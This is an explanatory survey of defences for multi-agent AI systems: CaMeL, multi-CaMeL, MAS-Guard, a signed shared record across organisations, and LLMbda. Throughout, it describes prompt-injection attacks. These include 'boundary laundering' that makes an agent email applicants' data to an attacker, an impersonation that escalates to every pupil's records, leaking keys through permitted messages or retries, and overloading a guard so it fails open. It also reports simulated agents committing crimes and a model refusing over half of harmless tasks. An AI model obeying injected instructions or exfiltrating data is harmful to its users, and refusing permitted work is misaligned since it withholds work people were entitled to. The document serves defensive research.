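Running CaMeL on each agent separately doesn't protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each under CaMeL with no additional policies. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

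The coordinator and the database agent treated the planted text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted instructions and added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because outside text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

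They also prove that if a system has more than one agent and any of its tools returns untrusted data, protecting the agents separately can't guarantee control-flow integrity for the whole system. The proof assumes only that agents can do ordinary things, such as using the result of one tool in a request to another.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the contents of the values, though its program can use them later. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. Labels stay attached to the values, so policies still apply after the data passes to another agent.

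The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinator delegates to specialised agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents succeeded through boundary laundering.

These averages depend heavily on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still beat it. The proof and the attack on the GPT-5.2 agents are better reasons to use multi-CaMeL than the difference between 0.2% and 0.0%.

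The cost varied much more between models. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, without refused tasks | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised them as part of a prompt injection benchmark, so its row covers only 45 of the 97 tasks.

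Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths its planning model anticipated. In some tests, an agent that was asked for one machine's data got another's, and the program carried on because the plan included no check for that. Stronger models write better plans, which probably explains why they lost less.

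Multi-CaMeL also requires a strict hierarchy, in which each agent takes orders from only one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't extended it to agents that talk as equals or share a message board.

### MAS-Guard and agents that nobody can inspect

Every agent in a multi-CaMeL system has to run the same protective software. Ana can't require this of Ben's coding agent, because it belongs to him and she sees only its messages. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle for teams that include such outside agents.

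MAS-Guard attaches local guards to agents that the operator can inspect. These guard models look for injections in users' requests and tool results, and check whether an action fits what the user wanted. The action check skips tools that the operator has marked as read-only.

MAS-Guard checks messages in transit between all agents, including outside ones. The operator writes a charter for each agent, describing its role, the formats and subjects it may send or receive, and the abilities it may use. The operator also lists which agents may contact each other. Fixed checks enforce the permitted routes, formats and abilities, while a guard model judges whether the content of a message fits the charter. Any check can let a message through, return it with feedback, refer it to a person, or block it. If checks disagree, the strictest decision applies.

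Ana could let Ben's agent contact her reviewer but not her release agent, and the fixed checks would enforce this limit whatever his messages said. But she couldn't see whether an injection had already taken over Ben's agent, or undo anything it had done on his machine.

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three models. The average attack success rate fell from 27.1% to 4.8% on GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% on Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% on Grok 4.3. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by at most 1.6 percentage points.

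| Checks in use | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed checks on routes, formats and abilities | 26.4% |
| Guard model comparing messages with charters | 21.7% |
| Local guards | 7.8% |
| All of them | 4.8% |

Models that judge content provided nearly all the protection, and the fixed checks added very little. Most of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and tools the agents were supposed to have. Two of the six benchmarks also had only one agent, so the checks between agents had little to inspect. In one test, an attacker posing as the director of an online school turned a request about one pupil's quiz into a request for every pupil's records. The fixed checks and the local guards let it through, and only the comparison with the charter stopped it.

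The results probably overstate how well MAS-Guard would do against a determined attacker, because its protection depends on guard models and the attacks were not designed to beat it. They came from existing benchmarks or a reconstruction of one. MAS-Guard also fails open if its checks run past a deadline (45 seconds in these experiments), and an attacker might exploit this by overloading a guard model.

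The comparison included FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model much as CaMeL does. FIDES cut attack success from 24.0% to 1.2% on one multi-agent benchmark, but only from 44.6% to 39.3% on another that includes attacks in the user's own request. FIDES treats that request as trusted, so it isn't designed to block attacks there.

### Rules that every owner checks

CaMeL and MAS-Guard both depend on somebody running the enforcing software honestly. When the agents have different owners, those owners may not agree on who should run it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested an alternative in which every organisation keeps a copy of a shared record and checks each action itself.

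Before acting, an agent adds an entry to the record, signed with its own key. Each organisation's software checks the entry against rules they have all agreed on, such as which tools an agent may use and how often. In the study with several owners, an action took effect only after every organisation except the agent's own had accepted it, so a dishonest organisation couldn't approve its own agents' rule violations.

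The researchers ran four studies in their simulated town, totaling 79 runs. In the 18 runs where strict rules governed a shared record, the software refused 341 attempted crimes and none took place. This was almost certain, because committing a crime required one of four tools that the rules prohibited. The result shows that the software worked as intended, not that the agents became better behaved.

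Signing alone made no clear difference. When agents signed every action but no rule stopped them, runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 without signatures. With only three runs of each, and between 0 and 33 crimes per run, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Punishment didn't deter the agents that received it. In the study that made reporting easiest, the punished agent committed another crime after 49 of 57 punishments, and seven of the other eight punishments came just before a run ended. But 54 of the 57 went to one agent, Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict. Better proof may have restrained the other agents, which committed 11 crimes when a signed record could prove any reported crime and 28 when proof depended on witnesses. The agents also knew how likely a crime was to be proved, so this knowledge may have mattered as much as the proof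 itself.

When the researchers compared the shared record with a central host, the dishonest organisation excused its own agents' crimes and also filed false reports against the other organisations.

| Who checked the actions | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Dishonest central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, all honest | 0 | None filed |
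| Every organisation, one dishonest | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The agents did little to protect themselves from the cheating. They kept filing complaints that the host ignored, and none proposed removing any of the dishonest organisation's agents.

The researchers, who had a stake in the protocol because they built it, registered their plans in advance and published all the runs. But they used only one model, a version of Grok, and Anchor committed most of the crimes.

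The test did not cover another way to cheat, refusing honest actions. If every other organisation has to accept an action, a dishonest one could halt its rivals' work this way. In these runs, the dishonest organisation applied the rules fairly to everyone else.

### Permitted messages that deceive

The agents in the town could still lie, insult one another and conspire through ordinary messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't count these harms, and their rules couldn't have prevented them. A fixed rule can verify that Ben's account sent a note to Ana's reviewer, and that the note was short enough and in the right format, but not that the security check it mentions ever happened.

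Ana can sometimes avoid judging such a claim. She could have a scanning service sign an entry in the record after each check, and forbid any merge without that entry. Ben's note would then make no difference, because the rule requires the scanner's signature. This works for claims that a trusted source can confirm. The signature doesn't show whether the scanner is right about the code, and no scanner can be right about every program.

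A permitted message can also carry secrets. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message. Restricting messages to fixed choices slows the leak. A field that allows only "approve" or "reject" carries at most one bit. An agent would therefore need at least 128 such messages to leak a 128-bit key, whereas one free-text comment could hold the whole key.

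A rule also has to cover every way of causing the harm. In some runs, Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a small number of each crime. After agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation, they turned to punching.

### Strict policies and careless settings

Strict policies can make an agent much less useful. In Garby and colleagues' reruns on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished with the policies on, but some attacks succeeded with them off. An operator who loses half of an agent's work will still be tempted to switch the policies off.

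Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure this drawback. Their strict rules removed 4 of the agents' 39 tools, none of which an honest agent had any use for. Real permissions are seldom useful only to a dishonest agent. Ana's agent, for example, needs the same merge permission for a good change as for a bad one.

Whoever writes the policies can also get them wrong. If Ana's charter for the release agent omits a restriction, MAS-Guard won't enforce that restriction. If the charter is too narrow, MAS-Guard will block legitimate work. In one harmless test, it blocked a request for a document that contained only information the task allowed.

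Kachuee and colleagues had an AI system write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. For one privacy benchmark, every task's charter listed exactly which information was allowed and which was forbidden. Most operators won't have such a complete list, so their privacy results will probably be worse than those on the benchmark.

Some protections are off by default. According to the security company Sophos, OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a separate container for each session, which limits the files a hijacked agent can reach, but only if the user enables this option.

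### Flaws in the enforcing software

Even a well-chosen policy fails if the software applies it incorrectly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label secret information when a program skips a line. Suppose a program sets an answer to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the customer's bank balance is low. If the program makes the change, the interpreter labels the answer as secret. If the balance is high, the program skips that line and the answer keeps its public label, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email the answer to anyone.

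They also found a leak outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL may try again. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit about a secret, such as whether the first digit of a number is above 4. CaMeL doesn't track what its retries reveal, so an attacker who can cause enough of them can work out the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying, but it still has the problem with skipped lines.

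Garby and colleagues built their own programming language for agents, LLMbda, to rule out such mistakes. Its interpreter tracks labels through every operation, and a computer has checked the proofs that this tracking is correct. A program can declare outside text trustworthy, but only in an explicit step that a reviewer can find. Across three models, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policies.

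Both successful attacks targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the bill, and the agent paid it as asked. Without the step that declares text trustworthy, LLMbda would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of a genuine bill. CaMeL's developers had seen the same attack in their own tests and classed it as one their design is not meant to stop.

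The proofs also assume that the operator has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. They cover only software written in the language. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the internet through a flawed package service, and running a secure interpreter beside that service would not have blocked that route.
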